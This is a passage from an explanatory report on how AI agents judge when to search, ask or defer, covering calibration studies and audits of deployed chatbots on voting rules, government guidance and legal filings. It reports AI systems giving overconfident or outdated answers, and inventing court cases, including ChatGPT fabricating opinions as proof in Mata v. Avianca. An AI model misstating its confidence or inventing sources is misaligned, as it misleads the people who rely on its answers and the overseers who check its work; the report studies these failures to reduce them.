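More searching can make an agent worse at recognizing when no answer exists. This is a risk for a developer who tells an agent to keep searching until it is sure because a wrong filing does more harm than an extra lookup. In an experiment in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches and then fell. Accuracy in deciding when to abstain dropped from 52.3 to 46.3 percent as the number of searches grew. The number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) used for each correct response rose from 722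 to more than 9,000.

Agents probably search too much partly because their training gives them no reason to stop. *SAAS* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded only for correct final answers. It soon searched by default, even for questions it could answer from memory, and the share of its searches made after it already had enough information rose toward 50 percent. A later paper, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), concludes that agents rarely stop even after judging their own evidence useless. Claude similarly wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but did not act on it.

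The expected-score calculation gives a rough limit on how much to search. In the deposit example, each search deducts 0.1 points and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 points to the expected score, so another search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. A first search for the ordinance easily meets that threshold, while an eighth search with slightly different wording probably doesn't.

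However, a lookup that counts as unnecessary in these studies may be sensible in procedural work. *SAAS* treats a search as redundant if the model already knew enough, but a model can't tell from memory whether a rule has changed. Further searches are wasteful once the agent has found the current text.

### What simulated users and helpers hide

Nearly all these tests use a language model in place of a human user, which makes them cheap to repeat. Shi and colleagues checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented success. In *CAR-bench*, GPT-5 failed at least one of its five runs on 18 of the 240 tasks solely because the simulated user made mistakes. Such checks show whether the simulator followed its script, but a real customer may behave quite differently.

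*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. A simulated tenant would probably mention the city without being asked, so the agent would not have to recognize that it needed to ask. Real tenants would probably leave the city out more often, but they would also be more likely to object if the agent guessed wrong.

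Test results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing that model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulation made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English. People who need help with benefits or housing often differ from the typical user a simulator imitates, so tests may be least reliable for some of the people who most need the agent to ask the right question.

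The helper in HiL-Bench is even more idealized. It always has the missing information, never misremembers it, answers as many questions as the agent asks, and tells the agent when a question is irrelevant. But a tenant might not know whether the lease extends the deadline to 60 days, or might confidently give the date the lease ended when the agent asked for the date the key was returned. The agent would then have asked the right question but still lack the right fact, and none of HiL-Bench's scores measure whether the agent would check the tenant's answer against the lease.

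## Measurements of agents' confidence during a task

An agent needs a usable estimate of its own chance of success to defer at the right moment. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding jobs in which they earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted many jobs they should have declined. The overconfident agent in the deposit example made the same mistake.

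Five studies from 2026 measure or try to improve such estimates. Their tasks are coding, web research, mathematics and text games, and none of the studies tests agents in a new jurisdiction. The studies show how confidence changes over a long task, but not whether it falls when the rules are unfamiliar.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work began, the copy saw only the task and the existing code. It saw the record so far at three points during the work, and the finished change afterward. It could read the code but not run it.

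| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a drop doesn't show that an agent has noticed it is in trouble. Claude's estimates dropped by an average of 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 points on the ones it didn't. If an office had told Claude to defer to a person whenever its estimate fell below 50 percent, Claude would probably have handed over most of its cases by the three-quarter mark, largely regardless of whether they needed a person.

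Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a successful task had a higher estimate than a failed one. On this measure, 50 percent is no better than guessing. Estimates made before the task scored 62 percent for GPT, 53 for Gemini and 64 for Claude. Estimates made afterward scored 58, 51 and 55, although the models then had more information. With 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance, but the score fell for all three models.

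A likely explanation is that finished work looks plausible and distracts from what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45 percent chance of success and listed the biggest risk as having to know a setting's exact name without an outside reference. After seeing the finished code, it estimated 82 percent, but the code failed. An agent could similarly recognize at the start that it doesn't know a city's ordinance, then overlook this once it has drafted a tidy claim. It would be safer to write the doubt down at the start and require a source before filing.

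Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers asked. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy and told it to consider signs of confusion. Changes in confidence may therefore depend more on the question than on how the work is progressing.

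### Why looking for faults helped

In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the model that its job was to find problems, and asked it to estimate the chance of success only after it had looked for them. The average estimate fell to 61 percent for GPT, 62 percent for Gemini and 47 percent for Claude. The share of failed tasks given at least a 70 percent chance of success fell from 72 percent in the ordinary review to 45 percent.

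Kaddour and colleagues think an ordinary reviewer mostly looks for signs that the work is right, and plausible work contains many such signs. In one task, the software had to include an extra identifier in its search results, and the attempted change failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and put its chance of success at 85 percent. The reviewer looking for faults followed the data further, found that a later step would drop the identifier, and put the chance at 25 percent.

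Part of the improvement came from lower estimates on failed and successful tasks alike, which bring any overconfident model's estimates closer to its actual success rate. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so the search for faults added almost no information. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates worked better, although that requires tasks with known results. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These two models seem to have found real faults, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

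The more skeptical review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, a small amount compared with the cost of a failed court claim. A reviewer told to find reasons a court might reject a Colorado deposit claim is more likely to check for the required notice than one asked whether the claim is correct. The skeptical reviewer must still know the notice rule or look it up.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of these shared predictions were correct.

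### Search and overconfidence

Searching is the usual way to deal with an unknown rule, so its effect on an agent's confidence matters here. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared this effect with that of a tool that runs code. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three setups: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use the tool well. The search tasks were factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the trained agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The coding tasks were mathematics problems, including those in MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition.

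To keep the comparison fair, they measured confidence only on questions that the model got wrong in all three setups.

| Questions | Tool | Right, no tool | Right, trained with tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Confidence when wrong, told to use tool | Confidence when wrong, trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
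| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. On Natural Questions, search raised the model's average confidence in its wrong answers from 88 to 95 percent, which matters because it crosses the 90 percent threshold from the deposit example.

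Although the remaining mistakes were harder to spot, search also made many more answers right, so it didn't necessarily make confidence less accurate overall. If the model without tools was about as confident when right as when wrong, its confidence on Natural Questions exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 53 points. On HotpotQA, the same comparison gives about 67 points without search and 70 with it.

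Xuan and colleagues' proposed explanation is that code can fail visibly, since a faulty program often stops with an error message. A search nearly always returns results, and these tend to share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The agent may then treat searching as due diligence and the presence of results as support for its answer. Xuan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, an agent that finds Illinois law instead of Chicago's ordinance could become more certain of the wrong deadline.

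If they are right, a lookup tool that can fail would be safer than an open search. One example is the tool in Vals AI's tax test that retrieves laws by citation. A tool that also required the city and date could return nothing when it had no ordinance for that place. But even that tool would not reveal that the agent had misread a real rule.

Other results suggest that the effect depends on what a search can find. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in assigning confidence levels to scientific claims from 48.7 to 89.3 percent, although the task tested its judgment of the claims and not of its own work. In *TimeSeek* (2026), search consistently helped agents forecast events in economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and for science and technology. Search may likewise help an agent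 when a city publishes its current ordinance clearly, and hurt when the top result is an old summary.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent on both its answer and the confidence it states. With the weights in their formula set to 1, an answer with stated confidence q, from 0 to 1, earns

if right: 1 + (1 − (1 − q)²)

if wrong: −q²

Under this formula, an agent earns the most points on average when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70 percent, stating 70 percent earns an average of 1.19, compared with 1.10 for stating 100 percent.

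An earlier formula lacked the extra 1 for a right answer. If the agent had a 20 percent chance of being right, an honest attempt earned an average of only 0.04 points under that formula and a deliberately useless answer with zero confidence earned 0, so the agent had little reason to try. Under the new formula, the honest attempt earns an average of 0.24. When Xuan and colleagues trained the small model with the earlier formula, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43 to 22 percent. With the new formula, its accuracy was 46 percent, and its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

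The improvement carried over to 1,000 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, where calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and the ranking score rose from 70 to 76 percent. Two other small models also improved. An average gap of 19 points between confidence and accuracy is still large for an agent that has to decide whether to file a claim. Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on questions with short answers.

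### Confidence during long searches

Those questions required only brief searches. Confidence during longer research has received relatively little attention, according to *DualStake* (2026). *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in five open models: two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The study used 646 difficult questions, 200 from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times. It could make up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and it stated its confidence at each step.

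Halfway through their runs, the agents' average confidence was 77 percent, but only 31 percent of the runs succeeded. The two figures are not quite comparable. The main prompt was about whether the next step would yield useful information, not whether the final answer would be right, and a search can be useful even in a run that eventually fails.

The finding about ranking is firmer. Halfway through a run, the average ranking score was at most 60 percent for every signal Li and colleagues tried, including measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. It was still below 70 percent 90 percent of the way through, and then the score for stated confidence jumped to 85 percent at the end. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test on one model with two prompts that did ask about the final answer.

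The main reason seems to be that agents change direction. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 60 percent as it tried one clue at a time. Confidence was lowest, at 55 percent, on the search that combined the clues, but that search led to the right man, and the agent finished at 95 percent. A rule that stopped the agent at low confidence would have ended the run before it succeeded. At least 87 percent of the BrowseComp runs included a change of direction, and confidence became much more informative after the last change.

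A second model gave better early warnings than the agent's own confidence. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 check GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's ranking score was 68 percent, compared with 56 percent for GLM-4.7's confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better guide. If an agent has searched five times for a town's ordinance without finding it, those failed searches may be a better reason to defer than the confidence it reports.

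### Checking confidence before filing

These results support separating research from action. An agent handling a deposit claim should finish finding the rule and the facts, state its confidence, and only then file. If its confidence is low, it can restart the research without much harm. In Li and colleagues' experiments, restarting after a low final estimate produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps. Once the agent has filed the claim, it may no longer be able to restart.

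Some procedures also contain several steps that are hard to undo. An agent might send a demand letter, agree to binding dispute resolution and then file papers. When it sends the letter, its confidence in the whole case is still an early estimate, even if it has finished researching the letter. It would be better to treat each of these steps as the end of a separate task, with its own research and confidence estimate.

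Even the final estimate is not reliable enough to use alone. Suppose a system holds back every run that ends with confidence below 90 percent. Li and colleagues found that this cutoff caught 76 percent of failures, and that 88 percent of the runs it flagged were failures. On average, 62 of every 100 runs failed, so the system would hold back about 53 and release about 47, of which about 15 would be failures. Its selective risk would be roughly 32 percent, far above the 10 percent limit in the deposit example. Applying the same cutoff halfway through would flag about 93 of the 100 runs, although only 62 would fail.

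Final confidence was much more informative here than in the final reviews of SWE-bench Pro tasks, which were close to guessing. Coding itself does not explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on 89 command-line tasks, and their final ranking scores were 79 to 87 percent. Those agents had run commands and seen the results, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read. An agent that completes a benefits form is often closer to the reviewers' position, since it may not learn that the form is wrong until weeks after it has finished.

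The command-line tasks also gave better early signals, with ranking scores of 66 to 78 percent halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands leave lasting changes, which make an agent's early choices harder to abandon. Early confidence may likewise become more informative once an agent has committed to a particular court or form, but deferring is less useful by then.

### An estimator that uses the whole run

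Instead of asking the agent for its confidence, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a separate estimator on records of the agent's work. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token. The estimator uses 48 features, mostly calculated from these probabilities, in four groups:

- changes from one step to the next, such as a sudden loss of confidence
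- instability within a single step
- confidence in the first and last steps
- the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A simple formula multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a chance of success. Zhang and colleagues chose this formula over a more complex model because records of agents' work are expensive to collect. They used 500 tasks from each of six collections of questions, plus 448 from GPQA (graduate-level science) and 165 from GAIA (general assistant tasks that often require several tools). They tested six language models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.

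The table shows how the estimator did on a collection it had not trained on, compared with one trained on that same collection.

| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error | Error if trained on the test collection | Ranking score | Score if trained on the test collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven other collections | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 64.7% | 68.6% |
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 73.2% | 72.9% |
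| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 62.9% | 70.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 64.5% | 64.4% |

On GAIA, using only the token probabilities from the agent's last step gave an error of 0.382. The estimator reduced this error by more than two thirds without any GAIA examples, but its ranking score was only 65 percent. It was therefore much better at predicting how often the agent would succeed than at identifying the tasks it would fail.

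Training on a single collection gave mixed results on new tasks. The estimator trained on MMLU-Pro did well on StrategyQA, a different kind of task, with an error of 0.028. Zhang and colleagues link this to the short answers that both require. They attribute the large error on Humanity's Last Exam to differences in how agents reason through multiple-choice and open questions. A simpler explanation is that the agent probably succeeded much less often on the harder exam, so the estimates were apparently all far too high but in about the right order. The ranking score suggests this, since the transferred estimator ranked the exam's tasks as well as one trained on them.

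The same could happen in a new jurisdiction. An estimator trained on California claims might still rank Chicago claims sensibly, while its "90 percent" estimates were right closer to 40 percent of the time. A developer could correct the overall level of the estimates with a modest number of solved Chicago cases, but would first have to know it was wrong. The developer would also need the token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

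### Training confidence on final outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to predict the result of the whole task. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. During training, the agent attempted each task six times and stated its confidence at every step. Each statement then earned

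1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if that attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. A confident statement early in a failed attempt therefore scored badly even if the step itself was sensible.

On 128 new ALFWorld tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, and about 6 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always stating 6 percent confidence would have produced almost no calibration error.

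The agent also learned to distinguish tasks somewhat earlier. The ranking score rose from 56 percent to between 64 and 70 percent at the first step, before the simulation had responded to any of the agent's actions, and from 69 percent to between 74 and 79 percent over the first three steps. Among the tenth of these early steps in which the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. Those shares are well above the overall success rate of 20 percent, but far too low for an agent to file something unchecked.

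Most of this signal reflected differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no clear improvement from training in ALFWorld. In a second environment, TextWorld, there was some improvement in the first few steps. A larger model with 14 billion parameters improved slightly overall in ALFWorld, but the difference could be due to chance. Tests in WebShop, a simulated online store, produced too few successes to settle the question for live agents.

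Knowing which tasks are too hard is the more useful ability for deferral, because an agent could send an unfamiliar procedure to a person before doing any harm. But training brought little practical gain. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, it succeeded on about 36 percent of them before training and 35 to 36 percent afterward. The method also needs many attempts with known results. A simulation provides these immediately, but a court may take months to decide a deposit claim, and an agent has no past results in a jurisdiction where it has never worked.

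## Records and audits of deployed systems

The tests described so far used tasks that researchers had prepared. For deployed systems, the most useful evidence comes from audits, in which investigators ask a product a set of questions and measure how often it answers wrongly. Court decisions and news reports show how mistakes affected people, but not how many other requests the same product handled well. Nearly all the products involved are chatbots, so a person could still check the answer before acting on it.

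### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

American voting rules are a good test of whether AI agents recognize unfamiliar procedures. Registration deadlines and mail ballot rules differ between states and sometimes counties, and can change with each election. A voter who gets an answer for the wrong state or year can miss a deadline, as the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out.

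Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned an audit of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into trying to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

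About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products received the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent. The auditors found that accuracy depended more on the product than on the question, so most of the correct rules were probably available, and the products differed in whether they found and used them.

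For Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave voter registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. The district was known, so the error came from missing or outdated information about the rules. A voter who relied on the answer could have registered too late.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the auditors did part of the research through an API, the interface that developers use to build on a model. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. OpenAI's objection appears to concern a separate experiment, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates.

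OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now included data on these rules from Democracy Works, which compiles deadlines and requirements with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. This could help with unknown and outdated rules, much as the database filtered by date did in the German experiment. The audit's figure covers all of October, so it doesn't show how much the new data helped.

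In a second audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) collected 2,400 responses from six models. ISD tailored the questions to ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. It judged that 12 percent of the responses could meaningfully mislead a voter. Another 16 percent were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity.

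These omissions resemble the missing notice in a Colorado deposit claim. Every statement in such an answer is true, so checking each one would not reveal the omission. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models did so 61 to 66 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied most on outdated information.

Chatbots did much worse in a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which most expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. CBS News reported that four of the five chatbots said voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before Election Day, although the state had allowed Election Day registration since 2019. The questions and grading differed from those in the 2026 audits, so the drop from about half to 14 percent is only a rough sign of progress.

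Companies can also change a product during an audit. States United Democracy Center collected nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search between fall 2025 and winter 2026. Around February 2, Google's product began returning lists of links instead of written answers, especially for election questions. This is a form of abstention that can't misstate a deadline, but it leaves the voter to choose a source, and the lists did not consistently recommend official sites. Over the whole study, the two products directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

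### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others covered contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* scores the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

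Many of the answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or did not recognize that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. This matters for questions about voter ID, because people need photo identification to vote for the UK Parliament but not in Scottish council elections. If a user asks whether voters need ID without naming the place or the kind of election, a good answer would either ask for those details or explain how the rules differ.

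In the audit, an answer could also be wrong one day and right the next. The rule had not changed, so these reversals came from the product, perhaps from a different search result or from randomness in how the model writes. GPT-5 was similarly inconsistent from run to run in the simulated car. A benefits office that checked a chatbot only once could approve an answer that claimants would not get on another day.

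Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days gives up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but on only 22 subjects. The audit is therefore much better evidence about whether answers stay the same than about how often chatbots are wrong on public questions in general.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published results for GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot that answers only from official guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The service opened to users of the government's app in May 2026, drawing on 80,000 pages of guidance.

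Experts and automated tools judged 90 percent of answers accurate, up from 76 percent in the earliest test. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of the published guidance. The Government Digital Service says inaccurate answers often addressed only part of a question.

The chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions that its guidance covered. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applies to those answers, it answered about 79 of every 100 such questions accurately and 9 inaccurately, and left 12 unanswered. Its selective risk would be 10 percent, the break-even point in the deposit example. Most of these mistakes probably do less harm than a mistake in that example because the answers were often partly right, though the harm depends on which part was missing.

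In an early trial with 1,000 users, a government chatbot invented few answers, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. In a later pilot, the chatbot sometimes gave no answer when a question was unclear. The developers then let it ask the user to clarify, which is the right response when a question leaves out a jurisdiction or a necessary fact.

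GOV.UK Chat does not always ask for the information it needs. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a case in which the official rule was available, but the chatbot's answer left out a threshold and did not ask for the missing fact needed to tell whether the threshold applied. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that one of the developers' tests is whether a response is grounded, meaning that it strictly follows the guidance the system retrieved. An answer that repeats the general rule and omits the threshold could pass that test.

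These are the government's figures for its own product. Its claim that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than popular chatbots on questions about government would be stronger if an outside group had run the comparison.

### A city and an airline

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using the city's web pages as its source. In March 2024 the news organization The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot answered that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that shops could refuse cash and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips.

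The chatbot served only New York City, so the jurisdiction was clear. Two of the three answers seem to give general American rules instead of local ones. Federal law doesn't require private landlords to take vouchers or shops to take cash, but New York City's law does. This doesn't explain the answer about tips, because federal law also forbids employers to keep them. The chatbot had access to official sources, so evidently either retrieval failed to find the right page or the model did not follow it.

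In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers traveling after a death in the family could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

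The decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked, so it is not clear evidence about language models. It does show that a link is a weak safeguard, since the customer could have reached the correct rule in one click but nothing in the answer gave them a reason to look for it.

### Tax rules from the wrong country

Wang and Suresh cite a *CanadianSME* report that accountants in the 2026 tax season found American tax rules in AI advice to their Canadian clients. They also cite Yerty's guide to British employment disputes, which warns that general chatbots use law from the wrong country and miss employment tribunal deadlines.

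The clients probably did not say which country's rules they needed. A Canadian who asks in English about deducting a home office may not think to mention Canada, and Wang and Suresh's experiment showed that models often apply American rules to English questions that name no country. The clients may instead have named Canada and still received American rules, in which case the model did not know the Canadian rule or did not use it. Canada publishes its tax rules online, but a search would have helped only if the chatbot had first established which country's rules to look for.

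These accounts come from professionals who saw the advice after something looked wrong. They show that the mistake happens in practice, but nobody counted how many clients received correct Canadian advice.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Automated systems were making decisions without the necessary facts before they used language models. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used such a system to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and it wrongly accused more than 20,000 people. According to Afane and colleagues, its designers had not equipped it to recognize when it had too little information. By the time its errors became known, the state had taken money from many people's wages or tax refunds. At least one woman died by suicide after the state charged her $50,000 in penalties.

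A mismatch between two records may be fraud, a clerical error or an honest misunderstanding, and the records alone can't always show which. The missing fact was the cause of the mismatch, which the claimant and the employer could often have explained. An official who didn't know the cause could have asked them and held the decision until they answered.

Michigan's system uses old technology, but it is closer than any of the chatbots to an agent that acts by itself. It issued findings that led to collection, so people could face the consequences before anyone had checked the findings.

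### Invented citations in court

The longest record of AI mistakes in legal procedure is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The entries are court and tribunal decisions, and most concern citations of cases that do not exist.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database leaves out false citations with no link to AI and any that a court did not notice or mention.

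*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known case. Two American lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers asked ChatGPT for proof and submitted the opinions it produced, which were also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

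In such cases, the user typically asks for a precedent that supports an argument. If the model finds no suitable case, whether or not one exists, it should report that. A source for checking citations is usually available. For example, the free service CourtListener can compare a citation with more than 18 million in its records, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most people in Charlotin's database represented themselves and may not have known to check, but more than 800 of the cases involve lawyers.

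People can also receive an invented case without consulting a chatbot. A senior English prosecutor cited one that apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by the blogger guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and others, *Hallucination Free?*, which found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. Checking that a cited case exists doesn't catch a real case that fails to support the point it is cited for, or one that a later court has set aside. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that had been set aside. Invented laws were rare in the experiment on Los Angeles, London and Sydney, so the database probably records the kind of legal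 error that is easiest to catch, not the most common kind.

### Why the count is hard to interpret

Charlotin's database held 206 cases in July 2025, 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 in November. The count can rise simply because more people file documents written with AI, so this growth doesn't mean that models became less reliable. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the database can't provide an error rate.

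The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better models and tools, but part of it may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database gained 879 entries between May 17 and November 23, while the quarterly figures include only about 700 cases for that period. If those figures are based on decision dates, about a fifth of the added entries were older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the latest quarters will also rise as more cases are found.

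Counts also depend on who compiles them and what they include. For the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 entries by October 2026, compared with the two or three he knew of in February 2025. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The two totals cover different periods and places, so the difference between them does not mean that either is wrong.

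### Errors and deferrals that leave no record

Courts are unusually good at exposing invented sources because opponents have a reason to look up every citation and judges explain the result publicly. Most procedures have no such opponent, and a tenant who never learns about a required notice, or a claimant who gives up after a wrong answer about eligibility, may not know that a chatbot was at fault.

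Users may not be suspicious enough to discover a system's mistakes. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users in its research thought GOV.UK Chat could not be wrong because its information came from GOV.UK, while others expected to notice any mistake. Neither belief would help a user report a wrong deadline, because it looks the same as a correct one.

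Good responses to a gap are even less visible. Newspapers and judges don't report the times a chatbot asked a Canadian where they lived or declined to invent a case. Collections of failures therefore can't show how often systems recognize what they don't know, or whether they are getting better at it. A developer could measure this by recording each time a system asks, searches or defers, and having an expert judge a sample of those decisions along with a sample of direct answers. GOV.UK Chat's published answer rate is a start, but it doesn't show how many of the unanswered questions, 12 percent of the total, the system should have answered.

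## How far general results carry over to procedural work

No study appears to have correlated models' general abstention scores with how well they defer on legal or administrative tasks, so the evidence on whether general scores carry over is indirect. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) correlates general reasoning with performance on bar exam subjects, but not abstention. A housing agency can look up how often a model guesses on AA-Omniscience, but no published score shows how well the model defers on an unfamiliar deposit rule.

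One argument that general results carry over to procedural work is that recognizing ignorance may be a single general skill. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found "unknown" features inside small models that responded to unfamiliar films, cities and songs alike. If the skill is general, a model that learns to stop guessing on trivia should also guess less about deposit law.

### Training models to abstain

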